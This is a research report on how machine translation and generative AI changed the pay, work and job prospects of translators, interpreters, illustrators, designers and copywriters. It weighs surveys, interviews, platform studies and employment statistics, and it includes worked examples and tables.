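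Gabriel Fairman, founder of the translation software company wxrks, argues that searches for Google Translate don't reflect how companies buy translation (Gomes, *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*). He has a point, because the search figures include students checking homework and may miss agencies that run their own translation software. But random error in a measure like this usually makes an effect look smaller than it is. The objection would explain away the result only if searches were tracking something else that hurts translators.

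A more serious problem seems to be that companies can buy written translation from other cities. If a company in Denver replaces a translator in Miami or Madrid with Google Translate, the lost job won't appear in Denver's figures. The study may therefore capture interpreting and other local language work better than written translation, and its estimate of 28,000 could be too low. The comparison also shows only that cities that used Google Translate heavily did worse than cities that used it lightly. A national total requires an assumption about how a city without it would have fared. The evidence that machine translation reduced employment is fairly good, but the size of the reduction is much less certain.

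Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that improvements in machine translation also reduced demand for language skills outside the translation profession, in all five languages they examined (Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German). In Frey's account, which draws on millions of job advertisements, employers requested these languages less often in places that used machine translation heavily. This matters to translators who want to leave the profession, because sales or customer service jobs that require a second language are an obvious alternative. The declines were milder in IT and engineering. Frey suggests that technical employers still value language skills for complicated exchanges, though job advertisements alone can't confirm that.

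### China and Europe

According to the Chinese translation industry's official 2026 development report, about 6.87 million people work in translation, up 0.9 per cent in a year, but the industry's output fell in 2025. Peng Tianyang, who heads the graduate translation school at Beijing International Studies University, cited the report in a talk covered by the journalist Fan Wenyang (樊文扬, 2026) in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' rice bowls?").

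Peng warned against too much pessimism about the output figure because it leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation. If a manufacturer replaces its translation agency with an AI service from a software company, the total falls by the agency's lost revenue and excludes what the software company earns. Measured output could therefore fall even in a year when Chinese businesses spent more on translation.

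This is a reasonable defence of the industry, but the missing revenue comes from machine translation, so counting it would not mean that translators earned more. According to Peng, Chinese companies already deliver nearly 30 per cent of translation tasks entirely by machine, and about 40 per cent by machine with a person correcting the draft.

China's headcount isn't very reassuring either. It is more than 90 times the American figure, although China has only about four times as many people, so it must be based on a much broader definition of who works in translation. A count that broad would hardly change if full-time translators lost half their work. Peng also runs a school that depends on students believing in the profession, although the figures come from the industry report.

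The European evidence is mostly personal testimony. Timothy B. Lee interviewed translators for Slow Boring in 2023, in an article quoted by the blog Chemjobber. Mark Hemming, a translator in the United Kingdom, thought rates had stayed about the same for 10 or 12 years and that well-paid work had become harder to get. After a decade of inflation, an unchanged rate means lower real pay unless the translator translates more words. Barbara Leon, who translates legal documents in Spain, works in a healthier part of the market, where mistakes are expensive and some courts and agencies require an expert's signature. Two translators can't represent all of Europe, but Hemming's account matches the slow erosion in the American wage data. Frey also mentions a 2024 survey in which over 75 per cent of translators feared that generative AI would reduce their incomes, but that figure doesn't show how many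 had already lost income.

### How revenue can grow while translators earn less

Growth in the American translation industry is a poor guide to translators' incomes, though people who are optimistic about translation often cite the size of the market. Frey writes that the industry grew from $33.5 billion to $37 billion between 2012 and 2021. That is a rise of 10 per cent over nine years in which consumer prices rose by about 18 per cent, so revenue fell after inflation. The total must also cover a great deal besides the work of American translators, because dividing $37 billion by the 78,300 interpreters and translators the bureau counted in 2023 gives more than $470,000 each.

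Even real growth in revenue wouldn't guarantee that translators earned more. Lee found that having a person check a machine's draft cost clients about 40 per cent less than conventional translation, and that clients responded by having more documents translated. The example below applies that discount to an imaginary agency that also halves its rate per word for translators and delivers half of the words without any human check.

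| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Words clients order | 10 million | 20 million |
| Price to clients per word | 20 cents | 12 cents |
| Agency's revenue | $2 million | $2.4 million |
| Words that translators work on | 10 million | 10 million |
| Translators' rate per word | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| Total paid to translators | $1 million | $0.5 million |

The volume of text doubles and revenue grows by a fifth, but the agency pays translators half as much in total. If the translators now work twice as fast, their hourly pay is unchanged, but they have only half as many hours of work to share. The price elasticity of demand in this example is about 1.4, which isn't enough to protect translators when the machine handles half of the words alone.

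Lee's 2023 account describes an earlier stage, when translators earned less per word but could make up for it by translating more words per hour. They can do that only while people still check most of the extra text. The chief executive of the translation company Unbabel told Tech.co that revenue per word would fall drastically and growing volume would sustain the business, with little need for people. Unbabel sells AI translation, so the forecast is partly a sales pitch, but if it is right, translators would earn almost nothing from the extra volume.

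Some of the money goes to other people in the industry. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) reports that the lower-value parts of the translation market are under threat, while technology-related employment looks healthy and a growing range of jobs is open to linguists. A translator who moves into one of these jobs may do well even as the official count of translators falls.

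## How did translators' work change, and which translators kept good work?

A translator who works from scratch reads the source text and decides how to put it in the other language. In post-editing, an agency first runs the text through machine translation software. It then sends a freelancer the original and the machine's draft, often mixed with passages saved from earlier jobs. The freelancer compares the two sentence by sentence and corrects the draft.

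The agency usually sets the rate too. Girletti and Lefer (*Lost in compensation*, 2025) surveyed 370 freelance translators in Belgium and Switzerland, and many said that agencies won't negotiate. Belgian agencies paid an average of €0.10 per word of source text for translation, €0.06 for post-editing and €0.03 for revision (checking another person's translation). In about four out of five post-editing arrangements priced by the word, the agency also paid less for passages similar to text already stored in the translation software.

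Nearly three-quarters of the Belgian respondents thought an hourly rate suited post-editing best. With an hourly rate, the agency pays for the extra time a freelancer spends fixing a bad machine draft, which it doesn't do with a per-word rate.

The agency also relies on the freelancer to catch the machine's mistakes. One translator told the Financial Times that the job means working fast enough to protect an hourly income while letting no errors through. Legal liability depends on the contract, but a freelancer who misses a mistake can lose the agency's next job, even though she had no say in which machine was used.

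Some agencies then drop the human check. O'Connor gathered from her interviews that more companies are doing so because they are increasingly satisfied with raw machine output. The Swedish business article *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026) also reports that more buyers are considering it, and that experts worry because errors are harder to find in text that sounds natural. A client who can't read the target language may not discover that the check was worth paying for until something goes wrong. The check would therefore probably disappear first where mistakes do little harm, as in an internal memo, and last where they could do serious harm, as in dosage instructions.

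### Can faster work make up for lower rates?

Čermoch, the Czech subtitler whose rate fell from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video, would have to work 3.3 times as fast to earn as much per hour as before.

Measured post-editing speeds vary widely. At the translation agency TranslateMedia, linguists working in 11 language pairs completed 66 per cent more words per hour when post-editing than when translating from scratch. They were 130 per cent faster from English into French, but 7 per cent slower from English into Swedish. The table applies those speeds to three reported rate cuts. Its last three columns show hourly income as a percentage of its earlier level.

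| Rate cut | Speed needed to break even | Average speed gain | English into French | English into Swedish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (average gap at Belgian agencies) | 1.7 times | 100% | 138% | 56% |
| 50% (reported by one translator to O'Connor) | 2 times | 83% | 115% | 47% |
| 70% (Čermoch's subtitles) | 3.3 times | 50% | 69% | 28% |

With the typical Belgian rate cut, an average post-editor earns about as much per hour as before, but none of these speeds would make up for Čermoch's cut. The last row is only a rough guide because subtitlers may save more or less time than people who translate documents.

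TranslateMedia's averages probably make post-editing look faster than it was. The agency's software stopped timing after two minutes without activity, so the figures leave out longer stretches of research and reading. The agency also tended to use post-editing for well-structured, repetitive texts, which are faster to translate. A few very fast jobs can also distort an average. From English into Polish, post-editing looked 18 per cent faster overall, but it was slightly slower once the 11 per cent of jobs with extreme speeds were excluded. One of those jobs had a recorded speed of 9,721 words per hour, which would leave a translator barely enough time to read both texts.

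Differences in speed between translators also matter. *QE4PE* (2025) describes an experiment on whether highlighting probable errors speeds up post-editing into Italian and Dutch. The highlights had mixed effects, and the translators who were fastest before the experiment mostly stayed fastest whatever kind of highlighting they had. A per-word rate that is tolerable for a fast freelancer can therefore be ruinous for a slower one. Paying by the word also rewards carelessness, since the easiest way to speed up is to check less.

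Swiss freelancers who worked directly for clients charged about 90 Swiss francs an hour for post-editing, roughly the same as for revising a human translation. This suggests that low pay for post-editing comes partly from agencies' bargaining power and not just from the task itself, though the post-editing figure comes from only 25 people.

Belgian agencies' rates for ordinary translation have stayed at around €0.10 per word since 2018, so inflation has reduced their value. A translator can still take a large pay cut if the agency moves her usual work into the lower-paid post-editing category, and a survey of translation rates alone would not show this.

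Post-editing is still less than half the work of most translators who answer surveys. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of members of the Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI), a British professional body. Post-editing averaged 23.5 per cent of their work, and nearly a fifth of them said it was more than half. In the paper's own survey of Quebec translators in late 2025, more respondents agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting towards post-editing. Members of professional associations are probably better established than the average translator, so these surveys may understate the change.

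### Which kinds of translation held up

No statistical series tracks translators' pay by market segment, such as legal, medical or literary translation. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, including four with Chinese translators in *年轻译员的窄路* (roughly, "Young translators' narrow road", 2026), a feature from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

| Segment | What protects human work | What translators and others report | Basis |
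|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Required signatures, costly mistakes | Signed work holds up, but some agency rates have halved | Two interviews |
| Medical | Regulation, costly mistakes | Steady orders at one Chinese company | One interview |
| Literary | Quality | Publishers still want human translators, but some offer post-editing at a quarter of normal pay | A talk, an interview and reported offers |
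| Conference interpreting | Secrecy, live discussion | Important meetings still hire people, while smaller ones use AI captions | One interview |
| Remote interpreting | Live conversation | The jobs remain, but conditions are worse | About six interviews and a union survey |
| Subtitles and manuals | Very little | Steep rate cuts | Interviews |

Legal requirements give translators the firmest protection, because a court that requires a qualified translator's signature will require it however good machine translation is. This explains why Barbara Leon's part of the Spanish legal market looked healthy in 2023. Legal subject matter alone doesn't give the same protection, since the translator who told O'Connor about halved word rates also handles legal and financial texts. Even a signature rule may not preserve the amount of work, because a qualified translator could correct a machine's draft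 and sign that.

Regulation and the consequences of mistakes protect medical translators' work. Anna, who owns a small Chinese translation company, told 虎嗅网 that drug approvals, foreign inspections and academic conferences keep orders steady. Her company has earned 600,000 to 700,000 yuan a year since 2023, well above its pandemic low of 300,000 to 400,000 but still below its peak. It has kept those earnings partly by giving up nearly all cheap written translation. Anna says top rates for written work used to be 350 to 500 yuan per thousand characters, and most clients will now pay only 150 to 200 or less.

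Confidentiality matters most for patents and closed meetings. Pan Ting, who translates patents in her spare time, won't rely entirely on AI because the documents contain technical secrets. She also finds that clients' originals often have omissions that a person needs to notice and resolve. The need to catch omissions will probably outlast the concern about secrecy, because a client worried about leaks can run translation software on its own computers.

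Literary translation depends more on quality. Peng Tianyang, quoted by 樊, said that no reputable publisher would print an unedited machine translation. But publishers can still pay someone to correct one, and German publishers have typically offered €2 to €8 per page for this, about a quarter of the average page rate for translating from scratch. Literary translation was also poorly paid before AI. Xia Tian, another translator in the Chinese feature, accepts only well-paid jobs, including books and academic works. He earns 110,000 to 160,000 yuan a year from them, but he also has a job at a pharmaceutical company.

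High-quality work does little to protect translators if clients can't recognise it. Translators of technical manuals are especially vulnerable because many buyers only need the instructions to be usable. One technical translator recently got an offer of 60 cents per line and had never before seen a rate below 80 cents.

### Interpreters kept more work, but not always better work

At conferences, AI captions can now replace an interpreter when a speaker simply reads from slides. Anna says many small and medium-sized Chinese events have switched to captions because they are cheap, even though they lag and get specialist terms wrong. She estimates that AI has cut interpreting orders by at least 20 per cent. She also mentions the pandemic and the withdrawal of foreign companies, and one business owner can't easily separate their effects from AI's.

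Clients still hire people for confidential meetings, high-level negotiations and specialist discussions with a lot of questions. Anna charges direct clients up to 8,000 yuan for a day of such work, and agencies pay her 4,500 to 5,000. Of all the interviews, hers gives the best evidence that a senior group survives, but she is one successful business owner with more than a decade of contacts.

Chinese demand for interpreters still seems broad. In the industry report Peng cited, 73 per cent of buyers of language services wanted in-person interpreting, 60 per cent written translation and 52.4 per cent AI translation. These are percentages of buyers, not of spending, so a company that halved its interpreting budget would still be counted in the 73 per cent.

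Remote interpreters, who work by phone or video, face a different problem in AI scheduling. For *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, Thompson (2026) interviewed about six employees of LanguageLine Solutions, an American company that supplies interpreters to hospitals, banks and government agencies. The company introduced AI software to schedule staff in 2025. Sara Ramirez, a Spanish interpreter, said she had as little as 15 seconds between calls at busy times, down from a few minutes, and that whole shifts disappeared from her schedule at short notice.

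In a separate survey of 161 LanguageLine workers, a majority reported high levels of burnout and too little time between calls. The Communications Workers of America ran the survey while trying to unionise the company, which is a reason to be cautious about the exact numbers. Still, the case illustrates how AI can make an interpreter's job worse without doing any translation, a change that employment figures would not show.

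### Did experience protect translators?

Even before ChatGPT, more experience didn't reliably bring translators higher pay. *Working Conditions of Audiovisual Translators in Europe* (Nikolić, Tonković and Díaz Cintas, 2026) reports a 2022 survey of 1,841 people in 23 European countries who translate films and television programmes. The survey found only a limited correlation between experience and income. In the 2024 British survey, only a quarter of respondents felt fairly paid for their experience, according to ITI's *Report reveals translator concerns over workload, pay and career sustainability* (2026).

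Having direct clients seems to matter more than seniority. ITI reports that translators with more direct work had more control, fairer pay and greater job satisfaction. The survey in Belgium and Switzerland points the same way:

| | Belgium | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Translators who work for direct clients | 87% | 99% |
| Translators who work for agencies | 78% | 41% |
| Average direct-client rate per word | €0.12 | €0.27 |
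| Average agency rate per word | €0.10 | €0.17 |
| Satisfied with their income | 38% | 60% |

Experience and direct clients are hard to separate because building a client list takes years. The Swiss respondents averaged 22 years' experience, against 16.5 in Belgium, and Switzerland is also a richer country. Girletti and Lefer warn that people close to leaving the profession may not have answered, which would make the profession look more content than it is. The European Language Industry Survey had the same problem on a larger scale, as the number of freelancers who responded fell from 919 in 2024 to 654 in 2025.

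Experienced translators have been leaving the industry, which is the most direct evidence against the idea that a senior group kept good work. O'Connor heard about these departures repeatedly in her interviews. In Thailand, a researcher interviewed about a dozen subtitlers every six months from 2017 to 2019. Nikolić and colleagues report that machine translation and the rate cuts it caused drove some of the experienced subtitlers out of the industry.

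The survey data are better evidence of translators' reluctance to do post-editing than of how many left the profession. In a 2022 French survey, 57 per cent of respondents refused post-editing because they found it uninteresting or poorly paid. ITI also found that experienced translators did less of it. Some may have been able to refuse because they had plenty of good clients, which would be evidence that a senior group survives. Others may have refused on principle and had no other work. Neither survey shows how many refusers still had enough work.

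There are signs that many don't. In the British survey, 78 respondents mentioned concern about not having enough work. In Quebec, 58 of 197 respondents were thinking of leaving because of AI, and another 35 were undecided. Only 39 of the Quebec respondents reported ten years' experience or less, so at least some of those thinking of leaving must have been experienced. However, people who say they are thinking of leaving often stay, and some of the older ones may retire soon anyway. Records of freelancers' activity on platforms are a better test of who leaves.

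Some survey results are less negative. Girletti and Lefer cite a 2024 European survey of 600 people in which about 70 per cent said their rates had risen or stayed stable, and just over a third reported less work. In *Love's labour's found?* (2026), Penet, Walker and Lambert report that most of the 216 British freelancers they studied still described their work as fulfilling, despite strong dissatisfaction with earnings and prospects. Fulfilment may keep some experienced translators in the profession even when the pay no longer justifies staying, so the number who stay is a poor measure of how many have good jobs.

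### Deskilling without easier work

Autor and Thompson's theory raised the question of whether correcting a machine's draft takes as much expertise as translating. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that checking a draft thoroughly is "two or three times harder than pure translation work". The post-editor has to understand the source and work out what the translation should say, without being swayed by a fluent draft that may be wrong.

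But many clients don't pay for thorough checking. A less experienced person can fix the obvious errors, and a client who can't judge the translation may not notice the others. So a job the market treats as less skilled may still take great skill to do well. The hard task remains but these clients stop paying for it, whereas in the theory's simplest case the machine takes over the hard task and leaves the worker an easy one.

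Post-edited translations aren't necessarily worse. TranslateMedia has a second linguist revise translations and asks for the same standard whether or not a machine wrote the first draft. These revisers worked 38 per cent faster on post-edited texts, but that may be because the texts were better, because they were simply easier, or because the revisers took less care.

### What happened to beginners?

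O'Connor found less experienced people taking over post-editing from those who left, while the Chinese translators said beginners had almost no way into the profession. Both could be true if beginners can find work, but not the kind that leads to a career. An agency may pay a newcomer to correct machine drafts, but she may never get the more demanding jobs that would make her attractive to a direct client.

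Tianyi, who trained as a conference interpreter, told 虎嗅网 that beginners used to learn at small forums, campus lectures and factory negotiations. Those jobs paid little, but they gave newcomers something to put on a CV. Clients now prefer interpreters with five or ten years of experience for important meetings. The remaining low-end jobs, such as accompanying visitors at trade fairs, pay only 300 to 500 yuan a day and do little to build a reputation. Tianyi now works in another field and interprets occasionally.

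Beginners in written translation may be losing chances to practise too. Bowker and Rodrigues note that AI increasingly translates the simple, general texts that trainees used to learn on. Of the 48 respondents in Quebec who could supervise a student placement, 13 were no longer willing to because of AI, 10 were less willing than before and 7 were more willing. The sample is small, but a shortage of placements could be serious because Quebec's professional association requires a work placement in the degrees that lead to the title of certified translator.

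New translators are also losing confidence in their career prospects. In the European Language Industry Survey, 69 per cent of translators with less than two years' experience considered translation a viable long-term career in 2024, but 41 per cent did in 2025. Staff jobs no longer look as safe either. The Canadian government's Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, plans to cut a quarter of its workforce by 2030.

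Some translator training is disappearing as well. In 2025 the Middlebury Institute of International Studies at Monterey, one of the world's best-known translation schools, announced that it would end its in-person graduate programmes in summer 2027. 樊 reports that many observers blame AI. One closure is weak evidence for that, since a school can close programmes for financial reasons unrelated to graduates' job prospects. But fewer students are also enrolling in Canadian translation programmes, and the experienced translators who might have trained them are, on average, getting closer to retirement.

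## Which illustrators, designers and copywriters lost work?

Businesses buy a lot of creative work by the piece, such as a logo, a product description or a picture for an article. Freelancers do much of this work, so freelance platforms are a good place to look for early losses. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023.

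One difference-in-differences analysis compared freelancers who write, edit and proofread with freelancers in less affected occupations, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Writers' jobs fell by 2 per cent and their earnings by 5.2 per cent relative to the comparison group. A second analysis in the same study did this for freelancers who sell design, image editing and art, before and after OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Their jobs fell by 2.1 per cent and their earnings by 5.2 per cent. A slump in demand for writing is unlikely to have caused such similar falls for artists seven months earlier, so AI is the most plausible cause of both. The result for artists is less certain because the data start only about three months before DALL-E 2 appeared, which leaves little time to check whether artists were already doing worse than other freelancers.

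The loss of jobs was probably larger than the 2 per cent that Hui and colleagues report. The chance that a writer started any job in a given month fell by about a tenth, and writers who did find work took 4.7 per cent fewer jobs. Together, these falls imply a drop of roughly 14 per cent in the total number of jobs. The discrepancy probably arises because Hui and colleagues converted the job counts with a formula that works like a logarithm but allows for zeros. Most freelancers on Upwork start no new job in a typical month, and with so many zeros the result can't safely be read as a percentage. Other studies of online labour markets report much bigger effects. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the fall in demand for easily replaced skills, such as writing and translation, at 20 to 50 per cent.

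### Did better freelancers keep their work?

Hui and colleagues measured freelancers' quality in six ways: number of past jobs, past earnings, the level of experience their clients had asked for, success rate, hourly rate and whether Upwork had given them a "Top Rated" badge. None of these protected freelancers from losing work, and those with higher past earnings lost more than others in both writing and image work. Many of the other differences were too small to distinguish from chance, so it is safer to conclude that quality didn't help than that it hurt.

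One possible reason is that the better freelancers charged more per job and didn't lower their prices much when a nearly free alternative arrived. AI may also have helped weaker freelancers produce better work, making the expensive ones seem less worth the money. Hui and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right because they had no data on job postings or on who was using AI.

Lysyakov and Viswanathan (2023), in *Threatened by AI*, seem to have found the opposite. They studied a website where clients hold design contests, before and after it introduced an AI system for simple logos. Some designers who had mostly entered the cheaper contests for simple logos left the site. Designers who had also entered contests for complex logos or other kinds of design shifted from the simple contests towards the complex ones. Less experienced designers were more likely to leave, according to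 a summary of the research by the University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2022).

Among the designers who stayed, those with a record of success submitted 30 to 60 per cent more designs within each contest, and their designs became more complex and more emotionally expressive. Unsuccessful designers entered 13 to 15 per cent more contests but didn't change their designs. The data Lysyakov and Viswanathan analysed included about four unsuccessful designers for each successful one.

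This looks like a senior group surviving by raising its standards, but the group may not have kept its pay. A design contest usually pays only the winner. If a designer submits 50 per cent more designs for the same prize and her chance of winning stays the same, she earns a third less per design on average.

### Why the two studies disagree

The logo system handled only simple logos, so a capable designer could move to work it couldn't do. ChatGPT and Midjourney had no such clear limit. A writer who moved from product descriptions to long articles would have found that clients could use ChatGPT for those too.

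The studies also measured quality differently. Lysyakov and Viswanathan looked at whether designers had previously done harder work. An Upwork badge shows mainly that clients were satisfied, and a freelancer can earn one by reliably writing hundreds of routine product descriptions. If AI replaces routine commercial work, being very good at it won't protect a freelancer. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hui and colleagues also checked the experience level clients had asked for, and it made no clear difference either.

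Hui and colleagues collected the freelancers' profiles in April 2023, so their data exclude anyone who had already closed an account. This could hide losses among beginners. Suppose that a fifth of beginners closed their accounts, while the remaining beginners kept all their work and top-rated freelancers each lost 5 per cent of theirs. Beginners as a group would have lost far more, but a researcher who could see only the surviving accounts would find no loss among beginners and a 5 per cent loss at the top. Data of this kind would miss the departures that Lysyakov and Viswanathan observed.

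Lysyakov and Viswanathan tracked where designers competed, while Hui and colleagues tracked what freelancers earned. When designers move into the harder contests, more people share the same prizes. So lower-tier designers may well leave while upper-tier designers stay and earn less.

### Stock images

Stock photographers and illustrators upload pictures for businesses to license. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest stock image websites, where buyers pay a monthly subscription and the artist receives 33 per cent of the price of each licensed image. On a $30 plan that covers ten images, the artist gets about $1 per image. The website charges the same for nearly every picture, so competition from AI can reduce the number of pictures an artist sells there but not their price.

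In December 2022 the website began to accept AI images if artists labelled them. It still banned them from "editorial" content, which includes pictures of real brands. Goldberg and Lam therefore compared searches such as "tennis ball", where AI images could compete, with searches for brands such as Starbucks. Their data covered about 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists. The Ryan Institute's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026) summarises newer estimates from the project, which Goldberg presented in May 2026.

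| Effect of admitting AI images | 2025 estimate | 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +78% | +136% |
| Active artists | +88% | +47% |
| Active artists working without AI | −23% | −29% |
| Total sales | +39% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | A substantial fall | −28% |

The estimates of market growth changed a lot in a year, while the estimated loss of human artists changed much less, so the loss estimate deserves more confidence. It may still be too high, because photographers may have responded to AI by taking more pictures of branded products. That would have increased activity in the comparison group and made the fall elsewhere look larger than it was.

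In the 2026 estimates, the number of artists working without AI and their total sales fell by nearly the same percentage, so average sales per remaining artist hardly changed. Goldberg and Lam think mainly low-quality artists left. If those artists had been selling less than average, their departure alone should have raised the average, so a flat average would mean that the artists who stayed were selling less than before. For example, if 29 artists each sold 5 images a month and another 71 each sold 10, total sales would be 855 a month. If the 29 then left and total sales fell by 28 per cent to about 616, the remaining artists would sell an average of 8.7 each, 13 per cent less than before.

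The evidence that weaker artists left is indirect. Goldberg and Lam trained a statistical model on pictures from before AI images arrived to predict from an image's appearance whether it would sell. By this measure, the quality of new human-made images rose by only about 2 per cent. That could be because weaker artists left, or because those who stayed worked harder, as the successful logo designers did.

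Human-made pictures of people fared better than other human-made pictures. The website requires a signed release from anyone shown in an image, and Goldberg and Lam suggest that a release is harder to provide for an AI-generated face. This requirement seems to have protected human work more reliably than quality did, as with signed legal translations.

Specialising in obscure subjects was less safe. In the 2025 analysis, AI images took over some of the smallest markets almost completely, perhaps because few people had found those subjects worth photographing. Yet the 2026 summary describes human artists differentiating themselves "into niches". Both findings can hold if the new niches are unusual styles and compositions rather than unusual subjects. AI images looked much alike, which left room for pictures that looked different. Even so, Goldberg and Lam estimated that the overall variety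 of images available to buyers rose by 28 to 35 per cent.

### Illustrators on fan-art websites

Many illustrators post free pictures to attract followers, then earn money from subscriptions or commissions. Pixiv is the largest website for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, examined what happened there after the October 2022 release of NovelAI, an image generator that was unusually good at this style. By November, AI had produced about 22 per cent of new illustrations but only 4 per cent of new comics, because the image generators of the time couldn't reliably keep a character looking the same from one panel to the next.

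Kim and colleagues compared illustrators with comic artists. They left out the fewer than 0.5 per cent of existing artists who adopted AI. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 per cent relative to comic artists', and by 14.3 per cent among those who linked to websites where they sold their work. Their pictures also received fewer bookmarks, which matter because attention brings in paying subscribers.

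An artist who uploads less hasn't necessarily lost paid work. She might be protesting, or keeping her pictures away from companies that train AI on them. Lin's *Hiding From Generative AI* found that digital artists on another website, DeviantArt, published 21 per cent fewer works than makers of crafts after the site added an image generator. But the site had also begun to include members' art in training data by default, so the fall may be largely a reaction to that. The Pixiv evidence points more clearly to competition, because uploads fell most among artists who drew characters from the franchises where AI pictures were most common. The most exposed artists also adapted, using fewer of the tags that were popular for AI pictures and drawing characters from a wider range of franchises.

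The fall on Pixiv was disproportionately large among the most productive 1 per cent of artists. Kim and colleagues measured productivity by uploads per month, so these artists may not have been highly skilled or well paid. The most popular human pictures looked safer, at least with the generators of the time. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024), an earlier study of Pixiv, found that AI pictures were more popular than human ones below the 90th percentile, while human pictures were more popular above it.

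Commissioned art is a counter-example. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, studied a leading Chinese website where clients hire artists, after an unexpected leak of an image generator made anime-style pictures cheaper to produce than pictures in other styles. Orders and revenue for anime-style work rose, and established artists gained. If prices fell along with costs, the rise in revenue implies that the price elasticity of demand was above 1.

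The difference from Pixiv may come from who used the tool. On the Chinese website, lower production costs could help an artist fill more orders, but almost none of Pixiv's existing artists adopted AI, so they faced the extra competition without the savings. Clients who commission a picture also need someone to interpret what they want, unlike buyers browsing finished stock images. However, the study covers only the early period after the leak, which could be the honeymoon phase in Qiao and colleagues' model.

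### How copywriters lost their clients

Copywriters have described how they lost work, although no comparable study follows them individually. *Copywriters Are Sharing What Three Years of AI Competition Actually Did* (Chan, 2025) summarises stories that the journalist Brian Merchant collected. The stories suggest a common sequence in which briefs become rarer, the remaining work turns into correcting AI drafts, and then the contract ends.

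A freelancer who wrote social media posts for small businesses saw her queue of work shrink each month. Long-standing clients disappeared, and she couldn't get an explanation. The company she worked for had dropped all its freelancers without telling them. It had started giving clients fill-in-the-blank templates that AI turned into posts, with a few employees managing the process.

Brian Penny had spent more than a decade ghostwriting articles for executives, based on interviews with them. When the executives began using ChatGPT to answer the interview questions, his job became cleaning up AI text. He was fed up by the end of 2023, and his income from writing fell from $40,000–$50,000 a year to $12,000. Another contributor, Jacques Reulet II, told Merchant in May 2025 that his job had become training AI to do what he used to train people to do. His employer laid him off six months later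 because the AI was good enough.

In translation, post-editing became an established type of work with its own rates. For these writers, correcting or training AI was more like a short stage before they left the profession. Experienced writers and business owners lost work too. Marcus Wiesner's agency had eight staff and $600,000 in annual revenue, but it made less than $10,000 in 2025. It wrote website copy for start-ups and small businesses, many of which decided that ChatGPT's copy was good enough.

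These accounts can't show how common such losses are. Merchant was collecting stories from people whose jobs AI had affected, so copywriters who still had plenty of work had little reason to write in. A few contributors hoped that businesses would tire of AI text and pay a premium for human writing. One predicted that writers would become like tailors, who now serve a small number of wealthy customers.

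Penny now makes about $30,000 a year selling images he generates with Midjourney on Adobe Stock. In a study like Goldberg and Lam's, he would count as one of the new artists expanding the market, although he entered it because AI had ruined his previous trade.

### Official figures for designers, artists and editors

American employment figures showed no clear damage to graphic designers until 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 212,720 employed graphic designers in May 2023, after a year of public image generators. According to Adobe's *The economic state of creative professions* (2026), which compiles the bureau's data, the number was 214,260 in May 2024 and then fell by 7.7 per cent to 197,830 in May 2025. The margin of error in the 2023 count was under 2 per cent, so the drop is too large to be sampling error.

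The timing fits AI better than it did for employed translators, whose numbers fell mainly before ChatGPT. But a single year's fall could also reflect cuts in marketing budgets, or employers giving similar work a different job title. The bureau's latest forecast has graphic design growing by 2.1 per cent between 2024 and 2034, but its 2024 starting point predates the fall.

| Occupation | Employees, May 2025 | Median pay | Change in median pay since 2015, after inflation |
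|---|---|---|---|
| Art directors | 53,070 | $114,850 | −5.8% |
| Graphic designers | 197,830 | $62,960 | −1.2% |
| Fine artists, including illustrators | 11,220 | $55,490 | −12.1% |
| Editors | 91,690 | $77,920 | +2.4% |
| Web and digital interface designers | 113,330 | $104,000 | +17.8% |

Art directors usually have more than five years' experience and supervise other designers, so they are a reasonable proxy for senior designers. They still earn far more than graphic designers, but their pay has fallen further behind inflation than graphic designers' pay has. Most of that decade came before generative AI, and the difference in pay growth appeared early, so AI can't be the main cause. Still, the figures give some reason to doubt that senior designers have been doing increasingly better than junior ones.

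Illustrators are much harder to track. The bureau groups them with painters and sculptors, and estimates that the group had about 26,500 people in 2024, including the self-employed. That is more than twice the number of employees. Employees' median pay fell by 8.4 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, but Adobe warns against reading much into a single year because the group is so small.

*The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2026) used household surveys as well as payroll data to include more of the self-employed. It compared artistic occupations more exposed to AI with those less exposed, before and after late 2022. In his summary, *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, Makridis reports no sharp early fall in the earnings of the more exposed occupations. Some estimates suggested weaker employment growth, but others didn't. Changes in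 working hours were clearer, and Makridis suggests that artists may have been trying out more ideas and revising more without earning more. Artists in a separate survey used AI mostly for generating ideas, drafting and other early stages of their work.

This is good evidence against a general collapse in artists' pay, but weaker evidence about illustrators in particular, because Makridis's measure of exposure covers only large language models. Illustrators mainly draw, so the measure could place them in the less exposed group even while clients were replacing them with Midjourney.

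## How much of the job loss in film, games, music and publishing is due to AI?

Film studios, game developers, record labels and publishers usually work in teams, under contracts that specify who owns the work. Some of these industries have lost a far larger share of their jobs than graphic design has. Politano (2026) reports in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* that American film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs in four years, nearly a third of the industry's jobs, and that written publishing lost more than 70,000.

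Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many of these jobs AI eliminated. In film and television, AI's share of the losses looks small so far, because other causes explain most of the decline. For games, music and books, there is too little evidence for even a rough estimate.

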